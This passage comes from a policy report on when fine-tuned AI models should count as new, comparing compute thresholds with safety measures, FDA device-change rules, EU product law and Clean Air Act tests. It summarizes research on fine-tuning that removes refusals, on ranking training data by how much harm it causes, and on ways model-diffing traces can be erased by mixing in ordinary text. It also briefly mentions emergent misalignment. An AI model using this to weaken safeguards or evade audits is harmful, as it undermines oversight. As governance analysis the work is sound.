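| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama, 1B) | Following instructions | 2.4% | 0.98 | 6.2-point gain |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen, 1.7B) | Programming | 1.9% | 0.97 | 13.5 points |
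| hh_harmful (Qwen, 1.7B) | Harmful answers | 0.2% | 0.98 | 2.7 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen, 1.7B) | Using tools | 0.1% | 0.71 | 18.5-point gain |

Neither measure sorts these models well. Sushi-Coder's refusal direction hardly moved, but the model lost almost as much safety as Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose direction changed drastically. Across the 12 smallest fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between similarity and the average loss on all four kinds of test was only −0.23. (A value of −1 would mean that more similar models always lost less.)

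Part of the problem is where and how the researchers measured. Choosing a different layer, or averaging over more tokens, shifted the similarity by about 0.5 for several models, although their behavior was the same. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests showed no weight change and a similarity of 1.00, because Han and Takahashi measured layer 28 and the fine-tuning had altered only layers 48 to 63.

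The measured weight change also depends on the reference model. The two Llama models with a weight change of 18.3 percent are exactly as far from the official chat model as Meta's base model is. Their makers probably started from the base model, in which case most of the measured change comes from Meta's own training.

The safety scores are also noisy, which would weaken any correlation. Three judge models rated the replies in the study, and in a check of about 280,000 replies, all three agreed only 22 percent of the time.

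### Scoring the training examples

The clearest case of a measure that predicts the change when compute does not is a risk score for each training example. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate how a single training step on the example would update the model's weights. The score is the part of that update in the direction from the original model toward a harmful version, minus the part in the direction toward a safer version.

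They scored the examples in Dolly and Alpaca. From each dataset, they took five groups of 1,000 examples, ranging from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group for ten epochs. The table lists the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer after training on Dolly.

| Risk of the 1,000 examples | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
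| Highest | 71.3% | 79.8% | 45.3% |
| High | 29.5% | 57.3% | 14.7% |
| Medium | 10.2% | 37.5% | 5.5% |
| Low | 7.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Lowest | 2.6% | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Within each column, the runs used the same model, settings and number of examples, so their compute could differ only if their examples differed in length. At about 250 tokens per example, each run on Llama-3.1-8B would have used roughly one six-millionth of the model's pretraining compute. A compute threshold would not distinguish between the five runs, but the risk score put them in the right order in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and harmful reference direction tested.

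Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also correctly ranked the runs on Llama-3.1-8B and on larger Qwen models, but they did not predict the size of the effect. The riskiest examples led to harmful answers 71 percent of the time in the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, 55 percent in the one with 14 billion and 29 percent in the one with 32 billion.

The size of the change is hard to predict partly because damage doesn't grow in proportion to how far the weights move. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights at first moved quickly in the harmful direction, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed, and the score fell below 1. Springer and colleagues cite other reports of models that stayed stable for several steps and then failed rapidly. A model that still looks safe may therefore become unsafe after only a little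 more movement.

A simpler score uses only the size of the update an example would cause. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned models on groups of 3,000 Dolly examples. Models trained on the examples with the largest updates kept 62 to 72 percent of their original safety, compared with 83 to 88 percent for models trained on examples with medium-sized updates. But size can be a misleading measure, because short answers tend to produce large updates. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues left out their correction for size, the gap between their riskiest and safest groups shrank from 69 points to 13, and the groups were no longer in the right order.

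### Model diffing

Researchers use model diffing to find what changed inside a model and by how much. They run the same texts through the original and fine-tuned models and record the activations at the same layer. They can then subtract one set of activations from the other or train a crosscoder on both.

A crosscoder is a separate, smaller network that reconstructs both models' activations from one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has one pattern for the original model and another for the fine-tuned model. The models share a feature if both patterns are strong, but if one is close to zero, the feature belongs to the other model. Researchers then read the texts that activate the feature most, and strengthen or suppress it to see whether the model's behavior changes.

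Simply subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's can reveal a lot about what fine-tuning changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both models and averaged the difference over the first five tokens. They translated this average into the words it most resembled, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what text the model would generate. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of numbers. The words recovered from its average difference included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", although the web texts had nothing to do with cats.

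The test of the method covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as treating a false claim as true or giving bad medical advice. An AI agent received the method's results, asked each model up to five questions and then guessed the purpose of the training. It identified the general purpose for 91 percent of the models, while an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no information about the activations identified it for 39 percent. The agent with the results got most of the details right for only 30 percent of the models.

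These traces are partly an artifact of how researchers build such models. When every training example concerns the same subject, the model learns to represent that subject even when it processes unrelated text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples greatly weakened the trace. With equal numbers of both, on average the agents could at best name the general topic. Most of the false belief remained in two of the three models tested this way.

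The strength of the trace is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary texts of similar length to the training examples would roughly double the compute but nearly erase the trace. Broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot also left little or no trace, although it changes behavior far more than training on a false fact about baking does.

Earlier crosscoders worked poorly on narrow fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) improves on them by prioritizing directions that differ between the original and fine-tuned models. In tests on ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it reliably found features that caused the trained behavior, but it only matched simpler methods that don't learn a list of features.

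*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different designs, which could help when nobody knows which model a modifier started from. The paper presents its results as leads that researchers must check with other methods. None of these studies tests whether diffing can predict a change in refusal rate.

### When each measure is available

| Measure | Earliest point | What it requires |
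|---|---|---|
| Compute or number of examples | Before training | A training plan |
| Risk score for each example | Before training | The data, the original weights and two reference directions |
| Capability profile | After training | Answers from both models |
| CAPA | After training | Answers from both models, preferably with probabilities |
| KL divergence | After training | Output probabilities from both models |
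| Weight distance | After training | Both sets of weights |
| Refusal directions | After training | Both sets of weights |
| Model diffing | After training | Both sets of weights |

A developer can also take the later measurements on copies saved during training and stop the run if the results look bad. But only the risk scores could replace compute in a decision made before training begins, and they take much more work. Someone has to train a harmful and a safer version of the model to find the reference directions, then calculate an update for every example. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a lab's online service can't access the weights, so the lab would have to do this work.

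For refusals, measures available only after training should also be compared with the refusal rate itself, which testers can measure without access to the weights. No study here shows that an internal measure is more accurate. Internal measures might be more useful for propensities that the test questions fail to bring out, but their record there is mixed so far. Minder and colleagues examined six models with emergent misalignment, among others, and the activation differences alone reliably revealed bad training data or odd behavior in three of the six.

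## When does a changed medical device need a new review?

In the United States, most medical devices that need a review before sale need another if a change could significantly affect their safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly changes their intended use. Neither condition depends on how much computation the change took. Retraining a diagnostic program on a few hundred scans can therefore require a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while rewriting much more of its code may not.

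These rules already apply to many AI programs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most went through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA judges the device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same afterward. This approach suits most hardware better than a program retrained every few months.

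### The rule for cleared devices

The federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new 510(k) submission for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for example in its design, materials or manufacturing process. It also requires one for a major change in the device's intended use. The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

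The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply the rule to software. A significant effect can be good or bad, so an improvement may need a review too. Because the regulation covers changes that "could" have such an effect, passing the usual tests afterward doesn't remove the need for a submission. If a manufacturer decides against a submission and then gets unexpected test results, it must reconsider.

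If the manufacturer wants the change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for instance by improving patients' outcomes, it will probably need a new submission without going any further. Otherwise it works through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does it only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
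3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or does it involve a new or changed safeguard that is necessary to prevent such harm?
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the manufacturer usually only has to record the change and its reasoning. If the answer to the third or fourth is yes, it probably has to make a new submission. Serious harm here means an injury that needs professional treatment, a permanent impairment or death. The FDA's companion document, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), covers changes of intended use.

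In the FDA's hypothetical examples, the answers depend little on the size of a change. In one, a laboratory analyzer cuts off a specimen number at an invalid character, reading "12345%678" as "12345", which could attach results to the wrong patient. The cleared specification already covered invalid characters, so the repair only brings the device back to that specification and needs no new submission. In another, an analyzer mixes new records with old ones because the specification was badly worded. The manufacturer has to rewrite the specification, so it must go on to the third question.

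In two other examples, a manufacturer wants to make a laboratory test run faster. Shortening the chemical reaction to gain 20 percent in speed requires a new submission because it could make the results less accurate, while moving samples into place more quickly to gain 5 percent does not. The requirement depends on how the change could affect the test results, and the FDA sets no percentage increase in speed that triggers a new submission.

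### A small retraining run and a large rewrite

Suppose a cleared program marks possible tumors on lung scans. On a test set of 1,000 scans with tumors, it finds 900. The manufacturer then retrains it on 200 new scans, and the new version finds 870.

If the original training used 100,000 scans, and the manufacturer used each new scan as many times as each old one, fine-tuning took 0.2 percent as much compute as the original training. That is about 1/170 of the European Commission's one-third threshold for general-purpose models. Yet the program now misses 130 tumors instead of 100, a 30 percent increase.

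Suppose the manufacturer instead rewrites the whole detection algorithm, and the new version still finds 900 of the 1,000 tumors. The table shows how the FDA's questions apply to both changes.

| Question | Retraining on 200 scans | Complete rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Only strengthens cybersecurity? | No | No |
| Only restores the cleared specification? | No | No |
| New or altered risk of serious harm? | Probably, since a missed tumor can be fatal | None identified |
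| New or changed safeguard needed? | Only if the manufacturer adds one to catch the extra misses | No |
| Could significantly affect clinical performance? | Yes | Not according to the test results |
| Likely outcome | New submission | Possibly a new submission anyway |

The retrained tumor program closely resembles one of the FDA's examples, in which a manufacturer adjusts an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. The device needs a new submission because the adjustment changes how many of these rhythms the algorithm detects. The tumor program would probably still have needed a new submission if it had found 930 tumors instead of 870.

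The rewrite is harder to judge. The FDA warns that completely rewriting a core algorithm may require a new submission even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because the rewrite could affect performance indirectly. The two versions could also behave differently despite their equal scores. As in the earlier CAPA example, the new version might find 50 tumors that the old one missed and miss 50 that the old one found.

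The size of a change matters because a large change may have unintended effects, but the FDA considers size together with what the changed code does. Replacing a company logo on every screen can mean editing many software modules, but is still unlikely to need a new submission.

### The stricter rule for high-risk devices

The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence from the manufacturer. Under 21 CFR 814.39, the manufacturer must file a supplement and wait for approval before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The effect doesn't have to be significant, and the FDA describes this requirement as broader than the one for 510(k) devices. The FDA's *PMA Conditions of Approval* lists exceptions, including some changes that need only a special supplement.

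If the tumor program had premarket approval, the manufacturer would find it hard to leave even a loss of five tumors in 1,000 out of a supplement. With a 510(k) clearance, it could argue that the loss wasn't significant. According to the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, a main indicator of which kind of submission to make is the data needed to show that the change is safe and effective.

### Approving changes in advance

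A company that retrains its program twice a year could need a new submission each time. To avoid this, the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a clear legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now submit a plan together with its device. If the FDA authorizes both, changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

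The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The latest version, the FDA's guidance of August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting scans from another make of scanner.
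- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, with pass marks set beforehand.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

A plan for the tumor program might allow retraining every six months, provided that each new version finds at least 890 of the 1,000 tumors and raises no more false alarms than before. The version that found 870 would fail, and the manufacturer would have to record the failure and keep the old version in use. A version that found 930 could go straight to hospitals, although without a plan it would probably have needed a new submission.

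Under such a plan, the amount of new data can serve only as a signal to start retraining. The FDA suggests that a manufacturer might retrain once it has collected a certain amount of data, or when new data begin to differ from the data the program was trained on. Whether the manufacturer may release the retrained program depends on the tests.

The manufacturer can't use a plan to give the device a new intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also says that a plan doesn't give blanket permission to replace the model with a different one. A company that departs from its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which is illegal.

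Fibresolve is a program that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The developers also checked whether the new version's results for subgroups of patients were meaningfully worse than the previous version's.

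Few manufacturers have followed this route. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. It found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4 percent, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents for 72 percent of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for, which were the three parts above and a way of notifying users. The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to wider use are still unidentified.

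The FDA has published draft guidance for devices in general, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a final version among the agency's priorities.

### The European rules

In the European Union, independent organizations called notified bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class. Under the Medical Device Regulation, once a device's design is approved, the notified body that certified the device must consent to changes that could affect safety, performance or the prescribed conditions of use. The American rules are similar, except that a government agency makes the decision.

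"Significant change" has a narrower role in Europe. Many older devices still have certificates from before the regulation took effect, and they may stay on the market for a transitional period as long as their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. A manufacturer that makes a significant change has to get certification under the new regulation before selling the changed device. Official guidance, MDCG 2020-3, explains which changes count.

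*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this guidance covers only the older certificates. For newer devices, manufacturers manage changes mainly through their quality systems and their notified bodies. The AI Act adds a separate test for "substantial modification", a term also used in other EU product law. It exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This exemption is similar to the American change control plan, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. The European Commission proposed simplifying the Medical Device Regulation in December 2025, so the rules on device changes may be revised.

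### Manufacturers judge their own changes

The FDA's test measures what matters much more directly than compute does, but it depends on the manufacturer to apply it honestly and well. If the manufacturer decides that a change isn't significant, it avoids the time and cost of a submission, and the FDA may never look at the change. The agency acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes reached different conclusions because of words such as "significant" and "major."

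The guidance relies mainly on record-keeping to guard against bad decisions. Manufacturers must review, approve and document design changes, even those that don't need a submission, and must show the records to an FDA investigator who asks for them. The records make a bad decision easier to discover later, but an inspection may come long after patients have started using the device. The guidance also includes more than 20 examples and invites companies to discuss unclear cases with the agency. It doesn't estimate how often manufacturers get the decision wrong.

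A change control plan leaves less to the manufacturer's judgment, because the FDA has agreed to the tests and pass marks beforehand. But the FDA authorizes a method of retraining, and the same method doesn't always produce an equally good model. Outside medicine, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports 59 runs of the same procedure for training a language model to detect false statements, with only the random seed changed. Most runs scored about 0.97 for accuracy, but about one in five fell short of the required score, and several did little better than guessing.

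Testing every version before release would catch failures like these, provided the tests cover the ability that failed. Testing each version matters because one successful retraining run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. The tests in the modification protocol are therefore more important than the description of the training.

### When small changes add up

Suppose the tumor program goes through 12 updates, and each version finds five fewer tumors than the one before. A manufacturer that compared each version only with its predecessor would see a loss of half a percentage point each time, and might reasonably call each loss insignificant. But after the last update, the program finds only 840 of the 1,000 tumors, down from 900.

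The FDA therefore requires a comparison with the last version it cleared, not the last version the manufacturer released. By that standard the losses are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 60 tumors, and the manufacturer has to submit the device for review once the total becomes significant. When a manufacturer changes several things at once, it has to assess each change separately and then all of them together.

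Each time the FDA clears a new version, that version becomes the baseline. If the FDA cleared one that found 870 tumors, later versions would have to be compared with 870 instead of 900. Performance could therefore decline slowly over several clearances, but only if reviewers accepted each decline.

Change control plans need an additional comparison because a manufacturer can release many versions without a new clearance. The FDA recommends testing each one against both the original device and the latest modified version. If the original found 900 tumors, the latest version finds 950 and a new one finds 910, the new version beats the original but finds 40 fewer tumors than the version doctors now use. Testing it only against the original would miss that loss. The comparison with the original is still needed because small losses from one version to the next can add up.

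When a manufacturer uses an older device with a plan as the reference for a new 510(k), it must compare against the version the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become a reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

A fixed baseline would also work better for language models than adding up compute. A thousand fine-tuning runs the size of the one in the earlier worked example would together use only one ten-thousandth of the original training compute, even if they removed all of a model's refusals. The compute total also keeps growing when later training largely reverses a change, as it did for the misaligned copy of GPT-4o.

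### The need for an intended use

All of these rules depend on knowing what the device is for. The tumor program has one task, so its manufacturer can list the ways the program might fail, decide which failures could seriously hurt someone, and measure how often they happen. The FDA's fourth question is about performance tied to the intended use, and a change control plan has to stay within that use.

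A general-purpose language model has no comparable list. People use the same model to write code, plan meals and ask about their symptoms, and a change that makes it better at one task may make it worse at another. The FDA also tells manufacturers to look for unintended consequences, such as a new operating system that interferes with a device's other software. But in a language model, those consequences can appear in behavior unrelated to the original change, as emergent misalignment shows.

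As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March the agency gave a patient-facing program from the company RecovryAI breakthrough designation, which can speed up a review but is not permission to sell. Some people want an entirely new framework for such devices, such as one that regulates them more like health care providers.

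A company that builds a product for one medical purpose on a general-purpose model can state the product's intended use and test each update against it. The developer of the underlying model can't do this for everything its customers might build. It could instead specify particular behavior, such as a minimum refusal rate on a fixed list of dangerous requests, and any proposal to use change control plans for general-purpose models would need a specification of that kind. Testing would then show the developer whether an update met the specification, but not whether it had affected harmful behavior that the specification left out.

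## When does a modified product count as a new product?

In EU law, a modified product generally counts as new when the change raises its risks, affects its compliance with safety requirements or gives it a different purpose. The definitions don't mention how much work the change took. American air-pollution law does have a test based on effort, under which an old plant can count as new if its replacement parts cost enough. But it also has a separate test for changes that make the plant pollute more.

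### The Blue Guide

The European Commission explains the EU's product rules in a handbook called the Blue Guide. The law firm Cooley (2022) summarizes the 2022 edition's three criteria for treating a modified product as new:

1. The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
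3. Someone makes the modified product available or, where the relevant rules cover it, puts it into service.

Suppose a dealer removes the blade guard from a table saw so that it can cut thicker wood, then sells it. The job takes five minutes, but the saw now does something its manufacturer didn't plan for and is more dangerous, so it counts as a new product. Another dealer spends three days replacing a saw's motor, bearings and every other worn part with identical ones. That saw does the same work at the same risk, so it is still the old product.

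The first dealer takes on the manufacturer's duties and must put their own name and address on the saw. But *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which Daniel Schnurr wrote for the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the Blue Guide doesn't require new tests of anything the change didn't affect. The guide has similar criteria for software, and an update can count as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance.

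### Four legal definitions

The Blue Guide is only guidance, but several EU laws contain their own versions of the test. The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as routers and apps.

| Law | What must change | Who judges first | Are planned changes exempt? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 13 | Safety, through a new or different hazard or a higher risk | The business making the change (consumers modifying products for their own use are exempt) | Yes, if the initial risk assessment foresaw them | The modifier has the manufacturer's duties for the affected part or the whole product |
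| Machinery Regulation, Article 3(16) | Safety, through a new hazard or a higher risk that requires new protective measures | Whoever makes the change | Yes, if the manufacturer foresaw or planned them | The modifier becomes the manufacturer and must have the machine's conformity assessed |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 3(30) | Compliance with cybersecurity requirements, or the intended purpose | Whoever makes the change | The definition has no exemption, but draft guidance considers whether the original risk assessment anticipated the risk | The modifier takes on the manufacturer's duties |
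| AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | Compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or the intended purpose | The provider or whoever else makes the change | Yes, if the initial conformity assessment covered them | The system needs a new conformity assessment, and an outside modifier becomes its provider |

The person making the change has to decide first whether it results in a new product, much as a medical-device manufacturer does in the United States. Authorities can check that decision later.

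The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has the hardest test to meet, because a change that increases risk counts only if the greater risk also requires new protective measures. The AI Act's wording is looser. A change only has to "affect" compliance, and CERRE takes this to include changes in how well a system meets the requirements. On that reading, even an improvement in accuracy could count.

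### A small and a large fine-tuning run

The AI Act's definition applies to high-risk systems, a category based mainly on what a system is for and separate from systemic risk. It includes systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

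Suppose a vendor sells a system that ranks applicants for shop jobs, built on the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example. The vendor fine-tunes it on 1,000 past hiring decisions, using one ten-millionth of the model's training compute. In a test with 100 women and 100 equally qualified men, the old version shortlists 40 women and 41 men, and the new version shortlists 28 women and 42 men. If the initial assessment didn't cover this change, the fine-tuning is very likely a substantial modification, because it affects how well the system meets the requirements on bias and accuracy.

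A second vendor trains the same model on another 6 trillion tokens of recent text, using 40 percent as much compute as the original training. This vendor described the update in its initial conformity assessment and set limits for accuracy and for differences between groups. The new version stays within those limits, so the run is not a substantial modification, even though it used 4 million times as much compute as the first vendor's.

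The one-third rule for general-purpose models would reverse the result in both cases. The first vendor is far below the threshold, while the second is above it and would probably become the provider of a new model, unless it also made the original. Under the same law, the second vendor's model could therefore count as new while the hiring system built on it counts as unchanged.

The second case is less clear if the vendor hadn't planned the update. Under Article 3(23), a run that doesn't affect compliance or purpose isn't a substantial modification, whatever its size. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new software architecture. A vendor following the recital might need a new assessment for a large run even if its tests found no problem.

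Some modifications require no training. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer has a system that was assessed for ranking job applicants and also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion. The retailer gives it performance reviews and attendance records and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings. According to the paper, this is likely a substantial modification unless the initial assessment anticipated the changes.

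The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to CERRE, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028 instead. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval in June 2026.

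The amendment also stops the AI Act from applying directly to products under the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. A manufacturer that fine-tunes the AI in a factory robot may therefore have to use the machinery definition, which is harder to meet.

### Criticisms of the AI Act's definition

CERRE mainly criticizes the definition for not separating routine updates from substantial modifications clearly enough. A company might retrain its hiring system regularly on the latest 12 months of applications, and each version might treat demographic groups slightly differently. Or it might lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, which changes the system's risks without any new code or data. The Act doesn't specify how much a change has to affect compliance to count as substantial.

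The result also depends on how broadly the provider wrote the initial assessment. A provider that lists many possible updates in advance can avoid later assessments, but this takes more work at the start.

A change to one system can also affect others. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery. A second uses the rating to suggest doses of anesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The first system's provider makes a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The same rating now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. No single system has undergone a substantial modification, but the risk to patients may have changed.

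General-purpose systems cause a more basic problem, because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a modified version with. They become high-risk when someone gives them a high-risk purpose, and it can be hard to tell when that happens. For example, personnel staff may gradually start using a general assistant to compare candidates.

The paper recommends that the Commission's AI Office publish criteria, a classification of typical changes, and lists of examples that do and don't count. It is open to numerical thresholds where feasible, though its example is a performance threshold, not one based on compute. It wants routine updates to stay exempt, and suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though it warns that the checks would add to companies' workload. (The series to which the paper belongs had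 support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow definition.)

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats the definition as an answer to the old philosophical question of when a changing thing stops being the same thing. In one case, a hospital system sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of disease among older people, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians consider it substantially different and want a full reassessment.

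On Ferrario's account, a system stays the same only while three things stay constant: its function, the requirements it must meet to work properly, and how well it meets them overall. The new fairness constraints change the requirements, so unless the provider planned for them, the hospital has a new system even if accuracy stays the same. The AI Act covers the first two conditions but gives no way to combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into an overall level.

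The paper also argues that providers can't realistically foresee every permissible change, especially with generative AI, and that vague wording may encourage them to avoid reassessment. The Act also doesn't specify when two systems on sale at the same time count as the same system. If one causes a serious incident, authorities need to know whether a nearly identical system sold under another name needs the same correction. This question would come up often with fine-tuned models, since many companies can build products on the same open weights.

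Ferrario suggests a combined score with a few broad levels, so that only a change of level would prompt a new assessment. This would prevent small fluctuations from triggering reviews, but it could also hide a serious loss of safety. Suppose the score is the average of a model's accuracy and its refusal rate. If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 70 to 90 percent and lowers the refusal rate from 95 to 75 percent, the average stays at 82.5 percent. The provider would also choose how much each measure counts toward the score, although Ferrario would require the provider to disclose and justify that choice.

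### Air pollution: a cost test and an emissions test

The US Clean Air Act sets standards for new industrial facilities that existing ones don't automatically have to meet. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore has to decide when an old facility has changed enough to count as new. It has used two separate tests since 1975.

The first measures effort. Under the federal rule *§ 60.15 Reconstruction* (eCFR), replacing parts of a facility counts as reconstruction if the new parts cost more than 50 percent of what a comparable new facility would cost and it is technologically and economically feasible to meet the standards. This applies "irrespective of any change in emission rate". An owner planning to exceed 50 percent must notify the EPA, normally 60 days before work begins, and the EPA decides whether the work counts as reconstruction.

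The second test is based on a change's effect. Under the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§ 60.14 Modification* (2026), a physical or operational change is a modification if it increases a facility's emission rate, measured in kilograms of pollutant per hour. Some changes, such as routine maintenance, are exempt. If standard estimates don't show whether the rate increased, the owner may have to measure emissions at least three times before the change and three times after it, under conditions as similar as possible.

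A dispute over a coal plant in Port Washington, Wisconsin, shows why the EPA needs both. The plant's five units dated from 1935 to 1950, and each originally produced 80 megawatts. By the late 1980s, one had shut down and the others had deteriorated. The owner planned an $87.5 million renovation to restore the original capacity and keep the plant running until 2010.

*Physical Change at a Major Stationary Source* (Clay, 1988), the EPA's memo on the case, puts the annualized cost of the renovation at about 15 percent of a new plant's. That was well below the 50 percent threshold, so the renovation didn't appear to be a reconstruction. But it would let the units burn more coal per hour. Restoring unit 4 from 55 to 80 megawatts, for example, would raise its maximum hourly emissions by roughly 45 percent if the fuel and pollution controls stayed the same. The EPA concluded that the renovation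 was probably a modification.

The owner argued that the plant's capacity after the renovation should be compared with its original capacity, which it would not exceed. The EPA instead used the plant's capacity just before the work as the baseline. A federal appeals court upheld the finding that the renovation was a modification, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990).

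Clay explains that the two tests are independent. The emissions test is meant to catch harmful changes that cost far less than half as much as a new plant. The cost test covers major rebuilding, whether or not emissions rise. Without the cost test, an owner could replace an old, dirty plant piece by piece and never have to meet modern standards, as long as emissions didn't rise.

So the EPA treats a high cost as a sign that the owner is making a long-term investment, not as an estimate of how much more the plant will pollute. Such an investment is a sensible time to require modern pollution controls, which also explains the cost test's second condition, that meeting the standards has to be feasible.

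### The limits of a cost threshold

A cost ratio can be hard to calculate near the threshold. In *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, Conti (2014) decided a case about new boilers at the Armstrong coal plant in Pennsylvania. The company's expert estimated that the boilers cost 45 percent as much as a comparable new facility for one unit and 46 percent for the other. Experts for the states suing the company started from the plant's original cost and adjusted it for inflation. Conti rejected their method, partly because it ignored changes in design, and ruled that neither project was a reconstruction.

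For the second unit, the boiler project cost $303 per kilowatt, compared with an estimated $659 for a new facility. The project would have reached the 50 percent line if that estimate had been about 8 percent lower. The one-third rule for AI models has the same weakness, since a small change in an estimate can change the result near the threshold.

Owners could also try to split a large project into smaller ones. A rule for some chemical facilities, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2024), adds up the costs of continuous replacement programs that begin within any two-year period. Another, eCFR's *§ 60.488 Reconstruction*, excludes the cost of frequently replaced parts such as pump seals, nuts and bolts.

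In 2003, the EPA decided that replacing a component with an equivalent one would count as routine maintenance, and so be exempt from review, if the new part cost no more than 20 percent of the whole process unit and met certain other conditions. The EPA reconsidered the rule but kept it, maintaining that it protected the environment. A federal appeals court struck down the exemption in 2006 because the Clean Air Act defines a modification as "any physical change" that increases emissions, which includes low-cost changes (ELR, *New York v. EPA*, 2006).

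The AI Act also has both kinds of test, but it applies the compute threshold to general-purpose models and the definition of substantial modification to high-risk systems. Suppose a company fine-tunes an ordinary chatbot to stop refusing requests, using one ten-millionth of the original training compute. The run is far below the one-third threshold, and the definition of substantial modification doesn't apply because the chatbot isn't a high-risk system. Only a case-by-case judgment by the European Commission could make the company a provider.

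## What tests have been proposed for modified AI models?

Most proposals keep compute as one trigger for a review and add another, such as a new risk, a weakened safeguard or a failed test. None is law yet. They differ mainly in how much testing someone who modifies a model would have to do before knowing whether the rules apply.

### Compute plus a risk scan

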